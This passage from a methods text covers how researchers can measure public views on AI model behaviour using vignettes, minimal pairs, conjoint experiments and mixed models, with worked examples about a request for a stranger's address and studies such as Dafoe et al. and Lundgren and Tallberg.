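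Another weakness of a scale from −10 to 10 is that people can give every criterion a 10, which shows what they care about but not what they would give up for it. A researcher can instead ask them to divide 100 points among the criteria. Even then, "severity" is hard to weigh in the abstract, because its importance depends on whether the worst result is a broken window or a death. It is better to ask about a definite change, such as how much more reluctant the assistant should be if the worst likely result is physical danger instead of an unwelcome visit. Respondents can rate the change that matters most at 100 and the others relative to it.

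Researchers can also ask what would change a person's mind. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people whether developers should build particular AI systems. Each person judged five systems, either for jobs (such as lawyer or schoolteacher) or for personal health (such as a nutrition planner). They gave a reason for each verdict and then a condition that would make them reverse it. For health systems, 53 percent of the conditions concerned how well the system worked, and 37 percent concerned its effects on society. For systems that would replace workers, effects on society came up slightly more often than how well the system worked (45 percent against 43).

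Such answers are more specific than ratings of importance. One participant would accept an AI that interviewed applicants for government benefits if it only read and screened the applications and did not decide on them. That answer includes a feature, two levels of it and a predicted change of verdict, so a researcher could turn it into a minimal pair. The percentages are less certain than the quotations because OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers, and it agreed least with human coders about effects on society.

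### When stated weights differ from inferred ones

People may not know how much each fact affects their judgments. *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1971) introduces a long review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of research on how people combine information into a judgment. Some of the studies compared the weights people said they used with weights inferred by regression. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overestimate their reliance on minor facts and underestimate their reliance on a few major ones. If they are right, someone who claims to weigh a requester's intent, age and occupation about equally may be deciding almost entirely by intent.

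Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their judgments using a general theory about what usually causes such judgments, not by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit.

In one experiment they reviewed, volunteers received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. Some had been given a good reason to continue and others a poor one. Those with the poor reason learned faster the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had decided the shocks weren't so bad. But they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then said they had held the new opinion a week earlier.

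Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes they said people couldn't report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's studies found evidence that participants did have some access to them. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to report accurately when an influence is both noticeable and plausible. A stated wish to attack someone is both, so people are probably right when they say it made them want the AI to refuse. They are less likely to know that a reply's length or a user's spelling affected them.

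Li and colleagues found a related gap between descriptions of people's values and their ratings. They had GPT-4.1 read 100 of a person's harm ratings, write a list of that person's values and use the list to predict 50 more ratings. The predictions were off by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 20 when GPT-4.1 used the 100 ratings directly and 26 when it had no information about the person. The list gave less than half the improvement that the ratings did. Because a model wrote the lists, the result doesn't show how well people know their own values, but it suggests that a sensible description of someone's values can leave out much of what predicts their verdicts.

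Stated weights can be wrong even when they predict verdicts well. Suppose three unrelated features vary equally and a person's true weights are 3, 2 and 1. If the person claims to weigh them equally, scores based on the claim still have a correlation of

(3 + 2 + 1) / √[(3² + 2² + 1²) × (1² + 1² + 1²)] = 6/√42 ≈ 0.93

with scores based on the true weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) went further and argued that even linear models with random weights make better predictions than human judges, as long as each feature counts in the right direction.

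In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a model using a full rubric for search results agreed with human verdicts on 79.3 percent of 2,000 pairs of result sets. Giving all the criteria equal weight lowered agreement only to 79.0 percent, while removing the negative criteria, which describe faults, lowered it to 72.8 percent. The choice of criteria affected prediction much more than their weights did. To check the weights, a developer has to vary the features and measure how the verdicts change.

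### Why stated reasons still matter

Advocates of asking people directly can reasonably reply that a developer's rules should do more than predict verdicts. The public can examine a reason, object to it and ask the developer to change it. Hitzig and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion for judging the assistant's reply is whether it encourages the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks an assistant shouldn't promote this as a norm can remove the criterion and see whether the ranking of models changes. Regression coefficients for features extracted by a language model are much harder to challenge in this way.

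People may also reject the weights inferred from their own choices, as many Moral Machine players seemed to do with social status. A rule favoring executives over homeless people would have matched their verdicts on the crashes but not the preferences they stated using sliders. Inferred weights better predict how the public will react to an assistant's behavior, while stated weights better show which rules people would defend, though they may still dislike the results of those rules.

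### Criteria that people name but do not use

A researcher who collects both kinds of weight from the same people can see where the weights differ. Suppose 200 people judge all eight versions of the address request and then divide 100 points among intent, severity and age. If their verdicts produce the percentages in the earlier table, the comparison might look like this.

| Feature | Average points given | Drop in support for helping (percentage points) | Share of the three drops (percent) |
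|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rather than kind intent | 40 | 47.5 | 56 |
| Physical danger rather than an unwelcome visit | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Requester aged 15 rather than 35 | 30 | 7.5 | 9 |

People gave age as many points as severity, but it had only a quarter of the effect on their verdicts. The researcher can check whether averaging produced this gap by looking at individuals, because the eight cases contain four pairs that differ only in age. If 120 people gave age at least 20 points, and 90 of them gave both cases in every pair the same verdict, then age had no visible effect on the verdicts of those 90.

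When people say age matters but it makes no difference to their verdicts, the researcher should test other explanations before concluding that they don't care about it. Some may have missed the requester's age in the text, which a question at the end would reveal. Others may have been thinking of a 9-year-old, so the researcher could add a case with a younger child. Still others may want the assistant to help a teenager more cautiously rather than refuse, and a choice between "help" and "decline" would hide this. If age still makes no difference after these checks, people probably named it because it sounds like it should matter.

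The order of the questions can also affect the result. People who have just given age 30 points may look for it in the vignettes, and those who judge eight cases first may choose points that justify their verdicts. Half the respondents should therefore assign points first, and the other half should judge the cases first. If the gap is much smaller in one group, answering the first set of questions probably influenced that group's answers to the second.

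CoVal's participants ranked responses and rated criteria, so researchers could try a similar comparison with their answers. Each prompt has only four responses and an average of 15.4 criteria, which is too few responses to make the comparison one prompt at a time. Researchers would have to group similar criteria from many prompts, such as all those that call for a legal warning, and test whether responses that met them ranked higher. Responses with legal warnings might also be longer or more polite, so to isolate the warning's effect, researchers would have to add or remove it without changing the rest of the response.

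When respondents' stated weights still don't match their verdicts, the researcher can show them the mismatch. Someone who learns that they gave age 30 points but treated a 15-year-old like an adult can change either the points or the verdicts. If most people lower the points, a rubric can give age little weight. But if most change their verdicts, a rubric fitted to the original verdicts would protect teenagers too little.

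## Does an edited vignette change only the feature it names?

The two versions of a vignette in a minimal pair differ in only one detail of the text, as advocates of the method say. But respondents imagine a whole situation from a few sentences, and changing one detail can change other parts of what they imagine. Someone who reads that the user is 15 instead of 35 may also picture a school quarrel, or a person too small to hurt anyone.

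Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, say that two versions of a vignette have *information equivalence* if switching between them does not change what respondents assume about anything else. A researcher needs this condition to hold for an edit to change only the feature it names. In symbols, Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every respondent i, where B stands for the respondent's beliefs about the rest of the scenario and 1 and 0 are the two versions. Randomization doesn't guarantee this, because two groups of similar respondents can still imagine different situations when they read different versions.

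Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey pointed out in an earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), that an edit can change more than the feature it names whether a researcher changes a single word or, as in a conjoint experiment, many words independently.

### Democracies with nuclear weapons

For their main experiment, Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They adapted a vignette by the political scientists Tomz and Weeks about a country that will have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Half the respondents read that the country was a democracy, and the other half read that it was not. The researchers asked whether the United States should attack the country's nuclear sites.

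They also asked about ten background facts, including the country's region, wealth, main religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to treat the answers as consequences of its present government. If the word "democracy" had changed only beliefs about the government, the two groups should have given the same answers on average.

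Among the 1,030 people who read the basic version, the groups differed in their beliefs about all ten facts. People who had read about a democracy were more likely to think the country was rich, white, Christian and an American ally. Dafoe and colleagues had predicted the direction of these differences from what tends to accompany democracy in the real world.

A second version stated whether the country was an ally, how much it traded with the United States and how strong its military was. This reduced the differences on alliance and trade, and on closely related facts such as joint military exercises, but large differences remained on region, wealth, religion, race and oil. Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, had little effect.

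The third version gave the country a history in which chance decided its form of government. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Some respondents read that the president survived and so did the democracy, and others read that the president died and the military took over. Whether the shot was fatal had nothing to do with the country's religion or oil, so respondents had little reason to infer anything else about the country from the outcome. This version reduced the differences most, although according to the 2015 draft those on region, religion and race were still detectable.

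In all three versions, people were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger in the version with the shooting. The original conclusion therefore held up, even though the basic vignette had changed ten other beliefs. A failure of information equivalence is a reason to doubt an effect but doesn't show that it is false.

### What readers infer from age and intent

The same reasoning applies to the address example, although nobody has run this test on it. Suppose the vignette leaves out the worst likely result, and respondents believe that one in five requests for a stranger's address would put someone in physical danger. They also believe that 60 percent of dangerous requesters would mention wanting a confrontation, compared with 10 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after a hostile statement is

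(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

After a kind statement, the same calculation gives 10 percent. The researcher edited only the purpose, but the perceived chance of danger rose from 10 to 60 percent.

In the earlier table, support for helping a 35-year-old with a kind purpose was 90 percent when the worst result was an unwelcome visit and 50 percent when it was physical danger. With a hostile purpose, the figures were 30 and 10 percent. If support falls in proportion to the perceived chance of danger, it will be 86 percent for the kind purpose and 18 percent for the hostile one. This 68-point drop is larger than the drop at either fixed level of severity (60 points for an unwelcome visit and 40 for physical danger).

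Whether 68 is the wrong answer depends on the question. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the effect of presenting information from the effect of believing one particular fact. An assistant also has only the user's words, and it can sensibly infer danger from a user's wish for a confrontation. If a rubric has a single line about the user's stated purpose, the developer should want that inference included.

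But if the rubric has a separate line about severity, the developer would count the danger twice. Subtracting 68 points for intent and the average of 30 for severity gives a drop of 98, but support in the table falls by only 80, from 90 to 10. Danger is also partly a consequence of hostile intent, whereas a country's form of government does not cause its location. A researcher can still choose to hold a consequence fixed, as Tomz and Weeks did with trade, but should say so.

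Age is harder to interpret because its effects may work in opposite directions. Suppose people are 15 points less willing to have the assistant help a 15-year-old than an equally dangerous adult. Suppose also that being 15 lowers the perceived chance of danger by 25 percentage points, and that certain danger would lower support by 40 points compared with no danger. The lower perceived danger then raises support by 10 points. The researcher would find an effect of only 5 points and might conclude that people hardly care about age. This could also explain why people who say that age matters seem to ignore it in their verdicts.

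### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to state the facts that respondents would otherwise assume. The vignette could say that the worst likely result is an unwelcome visit, whatever the user's purpose. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving such facts to some respondents and withholding them from others. In the example, the effect of intent would be 68 points without the statement and 60 with it, so the assumption would have contributed 8 points.

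Stating one fact leaves respondents free to assume others. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people judged a welfare applicant whose name suggested that she was either white or black. Adding an assessment of her quality as a worker made people's assumptions about her depend less on her name, but the name still affected how poor they thought her childhood had been and whether they thought she would soon have another child.

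Adding a fact to a vignette can even strengthen the unintended inferences that respondents draw from the edited feature. If a vignette places the nuclear country in the Middle East, respondents will infer more about its religion from the word "democracy" than before, because democracy and religion are more closely related there than in the world as a whole. Similarly, if the vignette says that the user and the other person used to live together, a hostile purpose may suggest domestic violence, which few respondents would have thought of if the two had only shared a bus.

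Longer vignettes leave respondents fewer details to imagine. Researchers writing for the website Political Violence at a Glance compared short vignettes with mock news stories and found stronger effects in the short ones, which they attributed to respondents making unintended assumptions. This finding supports the advocates of realistic cases. But respondents may tire of long texts, and every extra fact increases the risk that the facts won't fit together.

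The most direct check is to ask respondents what they inferred. After the verdict, the researcher can ask how likely it is that the user would hurt the person, with answers in five bands from "0–20 percent" to "81–100 percent". The question should normally come after the verdict so that it doesn't prompt respondents to think about violence before they judge, although Dafoe and colleagues found no sign of such an effect in a pilot study. Asking makes the survey longer, and it can detect a problem but not correct it. A researcher can't safely remove the effect of perceived danger by controlling for these answers in a regression, because people who tend to see danger may also be stricter for other reasons.

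A third remedy is to cross the suspected feature with the intended one, so that kind and hostile requests each appear with both levels of severity. Conjoint experiments do this, and estimating the main effects requires no additional respondents. But respondents have to believe what they read. "The user wants a confrontation, and the worst likely result is an unwelcome visit" may strike them as naive, and they may imagine violence anyway. In the nuclear experiment, the word "democracy" still affected beliefs about alliances and trade even though the vignette had stated both, perhaps because the questions were about the past.

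Researchers can also write several wordings for each level of a feature. A hostile user might want to "continue a quarrel", "demand an apology" or "get even". If only "get even" lowers support, the effect is specific to that phrase. If all three lower it by similar amounts, no single phrase is responsible. However, all three may suggest danger, so similar results wouldn't show whether respondents reacted to the hostility or to the danger they inferred from it. Each wording also gets only a third of the verdicts, so comparisons between wordings are less precise.

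Chance events like the shooting work best, but they suit few features of a request. Severity is one of them, since the stranger could have moved abroad last week or still be at home, and respondents would learn nothing about the user from either. It is hard to think of an accident that makes someone 15 or gives them a hostile purpose. Even a lottery can fail, as when Dafoe and colleagues told people that they had won or lost a place in their employer's day-care center, and the result still changed what people assumed about the employer. The researchers suspect that winners assumed there were many places and losers assumed few.

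### One version or both

Even if an edit changes only the intended feature, that feature's effect on verdicts can depend on whether respondents see one version or both. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Hsee asked 116 students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary tended to offer more.

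Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Someone who sees only one dictionary has to rely on the cover, which is easy to judge alone, while someone who sees both can compare the number of entries.

He tested this with two hypothetical programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The 112 students knew their own university's grading scale but had much less idea how much experience 70 programs represented. Students who saw only one candidate offered clearly higher salaries to the one with better grades. Those who saw both tended to favor the one with more experience. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) later reviewed many studies with similar reversals.

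The features that are easy to judge aren't always the important ones. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set of 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, although the larger set included everything in the smaller one.

Some features of a request to an assistant, particularly probabilities, are also hard to judge alone. Suppose a vignette puts the chance that the user will hurt the stranger at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. A respondent who sees only one figure may not know whether it is high for such a request, while one who sees both learns that harm is 20 times as likely in one version. Respondents can judge a user's wish for a confrontation without this comparison, so a study that shows each person one version will tend to understate the weight people give to probability relative to intent.

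Respondents who see both versions of a vignette may notice the edit and give it too much weight, or they may correct a bias that would otherwise have affected them. For example, someone who would unknowingly judge an applicant by her name will almost certainly notice the issue when two applications differ only in the name.

Separate judgments give a developer the better guide to how people will react to an assistant's replies, because people usually see those replies one conversation at a time. But the writers of a rubric have to decide how treatment should differ between requests, so they need people to compare requests. A researcher who wants both advantages can keep vignettes separate and give participants a standard for comparison, for example by saying how often requests of this kind end in violence.

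### Guessing what the researcher wants

Respondents who see both versions may also guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it, which creates a bias called a *demand effect*. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it by telling some people the hypothesis in advance. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, including the nuclear vignette and one about limiting welfare for someone who was either unlucky or lazy.

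About a third of respondents who were not told the hypothesis picked it from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, telling respondents the hypothesis raised the share who picked correctly by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another. But those who were told answered the experimental questions much as everyone else did, so the experiments' effects did not grow.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people an extra 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, this bonus increased the effect of democracy in the nuclear experiment by 14 points and the effect in the welfare experiment by about 5, although the second increase was barely distinguishable from chance. The bonus had no detectable effect among people from Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, who also seemed to pay less attention. Some respondents can evidently adjust their answers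 to support a researcher's hypothesis, but they don't seem to do so unless they are paid.

People who had correctly guessed an earlier hypothesis showed a later effect about 6 points larger than others did (standard error 4). If that difference were real and entirely due to a wish to help, it would inflate a typical effect from 18 points to about 21. An inflation of that size matters little for a large effect, but it could account for most of a 4-point effect of a requester's age.

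These results are reassuring about experiments that show each person one version. They are weaker evidence about minimal pairs shown side by side, because only the experiment on partisan news had people compare two items, and those items differed in both headline and source. The results also don't rule out that a respondent might notice that age has changed and sincerely decide that it should count.

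### More people or more cases

A researcher who has dealt with these problems still needs more than one story, which is why Knobe followed his story about a chairman with one about a lieutenant. Judd, Westfall and Kenny complain in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that researchers seldom account for the particular materials they happened to choose, despite many warnings.

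The usual analysis treats respondents as a sample from a larger population but treats the stories as if no others existed. The blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) describes this as the basic problem with standard statistics in psychology. A *mixed model* can treat both as samples. If each respondent judges every base case once, in a randomly chosen version, the model is

yᵢⱼ = a + uᵢ + wⱼ + (b + vᵢ + cⱼ)xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

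Here yᵢⱼ is respondent i's verdict on base case j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 for the edited version and 0 for the original. The constant a is the average verdict on the originals. The term uᵢ is how lenient or strict respondent i generally is, and wⱼ is how easy or hard case j is to approve. The edit's average effect is b, and vᵢ and cⱼ are how much the effect differs from b for respondent i and case j. The rest, eᵢⱼ, is noise.

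With n respondents and k base cases, and half of each person's and each case's verdicts on the edited version, the standard error of b is approximately

√(σᵥ²/n + σ_c²/k + 4σₑ²/(nk))

where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding term. Adding respondents shrinks the first and third parts, but not the second. Suppose verdicts run from 0 to 100, the edit's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across respondents and 20 across cases, and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. The standard errors, in points, are then as follows.

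| Respondents | 4 base cases | 12 base cases | 40 base cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

With four base cases, going from 100 respondents to 10,000 reduces the standard error by only one point. A hundred people who each judge 40 cases provide a much more precise estimate than 10,000 who each judge four, even though they give only a tenth as many verdicts. The standard error is still about 3.3 points if each of 1,000 people judges only ten of the 40 cases, as long as the researcher spreads the cases evenly.

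An analysis that ignores the differences between cases drops the middle part of the formula. For 10,000 people and four cases, it gives a standard error of 0.45 instead of 10, so an effect of 5 points looks like 11 standard errors when it is half of one. The smaller standard error is correct only for claims about those four requests. For claims about requests in general, four cases are too few to estimate the spread between cases well, and allowing for this widens the 95 percent confidence interval to about 32 points on either side of the estimate.

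The mixed model can't correct for a narrow choice of cases, such as 40 mild questions about diet and vaccines.

### Settling the question for one feature

To show that a requester's age affects verdicts, a researcher would need to find the effect across different wordings, different requests and different ways of presenting them. The study might use 40 requests, each with an older and a younger version of the user, and give the younger user's age as "I'm 15", "I'm in ninth grade" or "I'm too young to drive". Some respondents would see one version of each request, and the others would see both side by side. After giving their verdicts, some would also say how capable they thought the user was of hurting anyone.

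If support falls by about 10 points throughout and beliefs about danger hardly change, age itself is the best explanation. If "too young to drive" has no effect, readers may have missed the hint, and asking them the user's age would show whether they did. If the effect appears only when people see both versions, they think age should count once someone points it out, but they don't consider it on their own. A developer could still use that evidence to put age in the rubric, but shouldn't expect people who see only one conversation to notice the difference.

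The effect may also hold on average but vary widely between requests. If age lowers support by 30 points for advice on extreme dieting and not at all for help with algebra, a rubric that deducts the average from both would be wrong about both. The rubric would need to specify which kinds of request a user's age should affect.

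## Does an average effect describe what the public wants?

An average effect can hide differences between people as well as between requests. Suppose adding a warning about misuse raises support for a reply by 5 percentage points on average. Most people could still prefer the reply without the warning.

### A warning that most people don't want

In a hypothetical survey, respondents choose between pairs of replies to the address request. Each reply gives full or partial help, with or without a warning, and all four combinations are equally common. Everyone prefers full help, but 60 percent of respondents decide on fullness first and mildly prefer no warning. The other 40 percent decide on the warning first and want one. The table shows the percentage who would choose each row's reply over each column's. The last column gives the average against a randomly drawn reply, counting a pair of identical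 replies as 50.

| | Full, no warning | Full, warning | Partial, no warning | Partial, warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, no warning | – | 60 | 100 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Full, warning | 40 | – | 100 | 100 | 72.5 |
| Partial, no warning | 0 | 0 | – | 60 | 27.5 |
| Partial, warning | 40 | 0 | 40 | – | 32.5 |

For someone in the majority, adding a warning moves a reply down one place in a ranking of four, which lowers its chance of being chosen by 25 points. For someone in the minority, it moves the reply up two places and raises that chance by 50 points. The AMCE of a warning is therefore

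0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.50 = +0.05

Yet 60 percent of people prefer any given reply without the warning, and full help without a warning wins a majority against each of the other three replies.

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) identified this problem in experiments on voting. They proved that when all combinations of features are equally common, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is proportional to a difference in Borda scores, which count how many alternatives an option beats in each person's ranking. A feature that moves an option far up a few people's rankings and slightly down many others' can therefore have a positive AMCE. They concluded that the AMCE reveals little about most of the questions political scientists ask.

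The average can differ from the majority's view by more than in this example. If replies also varied in tone, and the majority cared more about tone than about warnings, a warning would lower a reply's chance of being chosen by only 12.5 points among the majority. It would still raise that chance by 50 points among people who decide on the warning first. The AMCE could then be positive even if almost 80 percent of people opposed the warning.

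Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2023), three of whom had introduced the AMCE, accept this result but not the conclusion. They reply that the AMCE measures a feature's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote against a randomly drawn opponent. Election researchers usually want to know that effect. Of the 82 articles on voting Bansak and colleagues reviewed, 87 percent studied vote shares or the equivalent for individual voters.

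They also argue that a majority preference can be trivial. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal. But candidates nearly always differ in ways that matter more, so handedness would decide few votes, and its AMCE would be close to zero.

Their defense works well for elections, where voters compare candidates who differ in many ways, and for a developer who wants to know which of two quite different models people would choose. But rubric writers considering whether to require a warning usually intend to keep the rest of the reply the same. They need to compare the same reply with and without the warning, and in the example most people prefer it without.

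The AMCE also measures intensity, but only in the limited sense of how often a feature determines which option people choose in the experiment. This may differ from how strongly they feel about the feature. For example, someone can detest warnings and still care more about getting full help.

A conjoint experiment is a poor way to count the people who prefer a feature, because each respondent gives too few verdicts for the researcher to tell reliably whether that person prefers it. Bansak and colleagues recommend a different design, such as a direct question. Showing each person two vignettes that differ only in that feature would also work.

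When respondents approve or disapprove of one reply at a time, the average effect is easier to interpret, because the AMCE is the change in the percentage who approve. Even then, a positive effect does not mean that a majority responded favorably to the feature. If a warning moves 15 percent of respondents from disapproval to approval and 10 percent the other way, approval rises by 5 points, although the other 75 percent give the same verdict with or without the warning.

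### Intent that matters only when harm is severe

The average can also be wrong for every request. Suppose people object to a hostile purpose only if the request could cause severe harm, and that the following percentages want the assistant to help.

| Stated intent | Slight harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 80 | 60 |
| Hostile | 80 | 20 |

Hostile intent has an average effect (AMCE) of −20 points, but the effect is zero when the harm is slight and −40 when it is severe. A rubric that always deducted 20 points for hostile intent would be too strict when the harm is slight and too lenient when it is severe.

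To test for the interaction, the researcher adds a product term to the regression:

support = b₀ + b₁(hostile) + b₂(severe) + b₃(hostile × severe)

Each word in parentheses equals 1 if it applies and 0 if not. From the table, b₀ = 80, b₁ = 0, b₂ = −20 and b₃ = −40. The interaction, b₃, is the difference between the two effects of intent, and the researcher tests whether it differs from zero. In the earlier example with 4,000 verdicts, its standard error was about 3.2 points before clustering, so an interaction of 40 points would be easy to detect.

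The coefficient b₁ is easy to misread because it measures the effect of hostility only when the harm is slight, which is the baseline. If the researcher had made severe harm the baseline, b₁ would be −40. The same verdicts would then seem to show that intent is irrelevant under one baseline and crucial under the other.

Egami and Imai (2019) proposed a way to measure interactions that doesn't depend on which level of each feature the researcher treats as the baseline. It compares support for each combination with what the features' separate averages would predict. Average support in the table is 60 percent. Support is 10 points lower for hostile requests and 20 points lower for severe ones, which predicts 30 percent support for a request that is both. Actual support is 20 percent. Support for each of the other three combinations also differs from the prediction by 10 points.

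Ten features have 45 possible two-way interactions, and about two would look significant at the 5 percent level even if none were real. A researcher should therefore choose in advance which plausible interactions to test, or confirm surprising ones with new respondents.

### Which requests to average over

If half of all requests could cause severe harm, the AMCE of intent in this table is −20 points. If only one request in 20 could, it is −2. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, call the first average, in which all combinations are equally common, the uniform AMCE. The population AMCE weights each combination by how often it occurs in a target population. The two can differ only if the feature interacts with others and the target distribution isn't uniform.

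In their review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, 88 percent of conjoint experiments used the uniform distribution for every feature. Ono and Burden (2019) also used it in an experiment in which 1,583 people each saw ten pairs of candidates and chose one candidate from each pair. Being a woman lowered a presidential candidate's chance of being chosen by 2.4 percentage points but had almost no effect for a congressional candidate (−0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.5).

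Two-thirds of the Republican candidates in that experiment were neutral on abortion or pro-choice. Among 296 real Republican legislators, de la Cuesta and colleagues found one who was pro-choice and two who were neutral. When they gave the profiles the characteristics of members of Congress, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. They attribute the original finding of almost no effect of gender to the many unrealistic profiles the uniform distribution produced. The presidential result hardly changed, because gender interacted little with the other features in that case.

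A researcher can match an experiment to real requests in two ways. One is to draw the vignettes from the real distribution. The other is to draw them uniformly and reweight afterwards, using a model that includes the two-way interactions. For the requests in the table, reweighting is simple:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−40) = −2

Each method estimates a different quantity more precisely. With 4,000 verdicts and a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, drawing cases from the real distribution estimates the population AMCE with a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for reweighting a uniform design. But only 200 of those verdicts are on severe cases, so the standard error for the effect of intent in those cases is 7.1 points. The uniform design produces 2,000 such verdicts and a standard error of 2.2. A developer who needs a rule for dangerous requests should therefore include more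 of them than users send, and reweight to estimate the overall average.

The developer may know how common each feature is but not how often the features occur together. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that a researcher can then draw each feature independently at its real frequency. The resulting average effect is correct as long as no interaction involves three or more features, an assumption the researcher can partly check.

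Real requests also leave out facts that a vignette usually states. A user who asks for an address may not state their age or purpose. In an experiment on candidates, Peterson (2017) randomized how many facts voters saw and found that sharing a candidate's party mattered much less when voters saw more facts. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest estimating such an effect separately for voters who see each additional fact 20 percent of the time and those who see it 80 percent of the time. A researcher studying assistants could vary whether the vignette gives the user's age. If users usually don't mention their age, a large effect of stating it will change few verdicts in practice.

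Matching real usage is still the wrong choice for some purposes. In the example, −2 points is the correct average effect of intent on support across all requests, but it would be a poor reason to ignore intent in the one request in 20 where it changes support by 40 points.

### Comparing groups of respondents

Researchers often estimate AMCEs separately for different groups, such as parents and other people. Comparing these estimates can mislead because every AMCE is relative to a baseline level, and the groups may feel differently about that baseline. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, therefore recommend comparing *marginal means*. A marginal mean is the average verdict on all cases that contain a given level, with no baseline subtracted.

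Suppose the percentages who approve of three replies are as follows.

| Reply | Parents | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 | 30 |
| Partial help | 60 | 60 |
| Full help | 40 | 40 |

These marginal means differ between the groups only for refusal. If refusal is the baseline, the AMCE of full help is −10 for parents and +10 for everyone else, even though 40 percent of each group approve of full help. A reader might wrongly conclude that parents dislike full help and other people like it. If full help is the baseline, the AMCE of partial help is +20 in both groups, and only the AMCE of refusal differs.

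Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used marginal means to compare views on AI regulation in seven countries. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each judged nine pairs of proposals. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

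Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. They had to choose one proposal from each pair, so the marginal means are about 56 percent for safety and 44 percent for innovation. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, so people must have chosen safety roughly 60 percent of the time when the aims differed. The result would be the same if every person chose safety six times in ten, so it doesn't show that 60 percent of people prefer safety.

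People also had smaller preferences, of about 3 points each, for governments over firms and for international over national regulation. But respondents in Brazil slightly preferred regulation by firms, and those in China preferred national regulation. Each country contributed about 2,000 people, so China and South Africa counted about equally even though China's population is far larger. The pooled result therefore describes an average country in the study better than it describes the world's public.

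The preference for governments is also uncertain because answering earlier questions may have created some of it. Respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. Compared with the first block of questions, their preference for governments was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The overall effect was about 3 points, so the preference must have been close to zero in the first block.

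The baseline problem doesn't arise with two-level features and forced choices, because each AMCE is the gap between two marginal means that always average 50 percent. It does arise with ratings. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher on a seven-point scale than people elsewhere did. Marginal means show this difference and an AMCE would subtract it out, but Lundgren and Tallberg think it probably reflects how people use rating scales rather than what they think of regulation. Comparing marginal means between groups is safest when the groups use the scale the same way.

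A feature's effect can also be statistically significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing, so showing that they differ requires testing the difference between their effects. In China, the preference for safety just missed significance (p = 0.072), but it reached significance when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights. People who saw AI as risky did have a much stronger preference for safety than those who saw it as an opportunity, while left- and right-wing respondents differed little.

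Interactions were small in this experiment. The largest two-way estimate, between safety and government, was 1.3 points (standard error 0.8). The average effect of safety would therefore be about the same whatever mix of these proposals people saw, although it varied between countries.

Even a careful comparison finds only disagreements between the groups a researcher has measured. In PluriHarms, the raters' recorded traits left most of the consistent differences between them unexplained.

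### Approval from both sides

A developer can look for a reply that each opposed group accepts, instead of averaging over the groups. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral reply to a controversial question this way.

The method first finds the replies on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other reply gains approval from one group without losing approval from the other. It then chooses the one with the smallest gap in approval between the groups, |s₁ − s₂|. The first step rules out a reply that both groups dislike equally if a better one is available. The sizes of the groups don't affect the choice.

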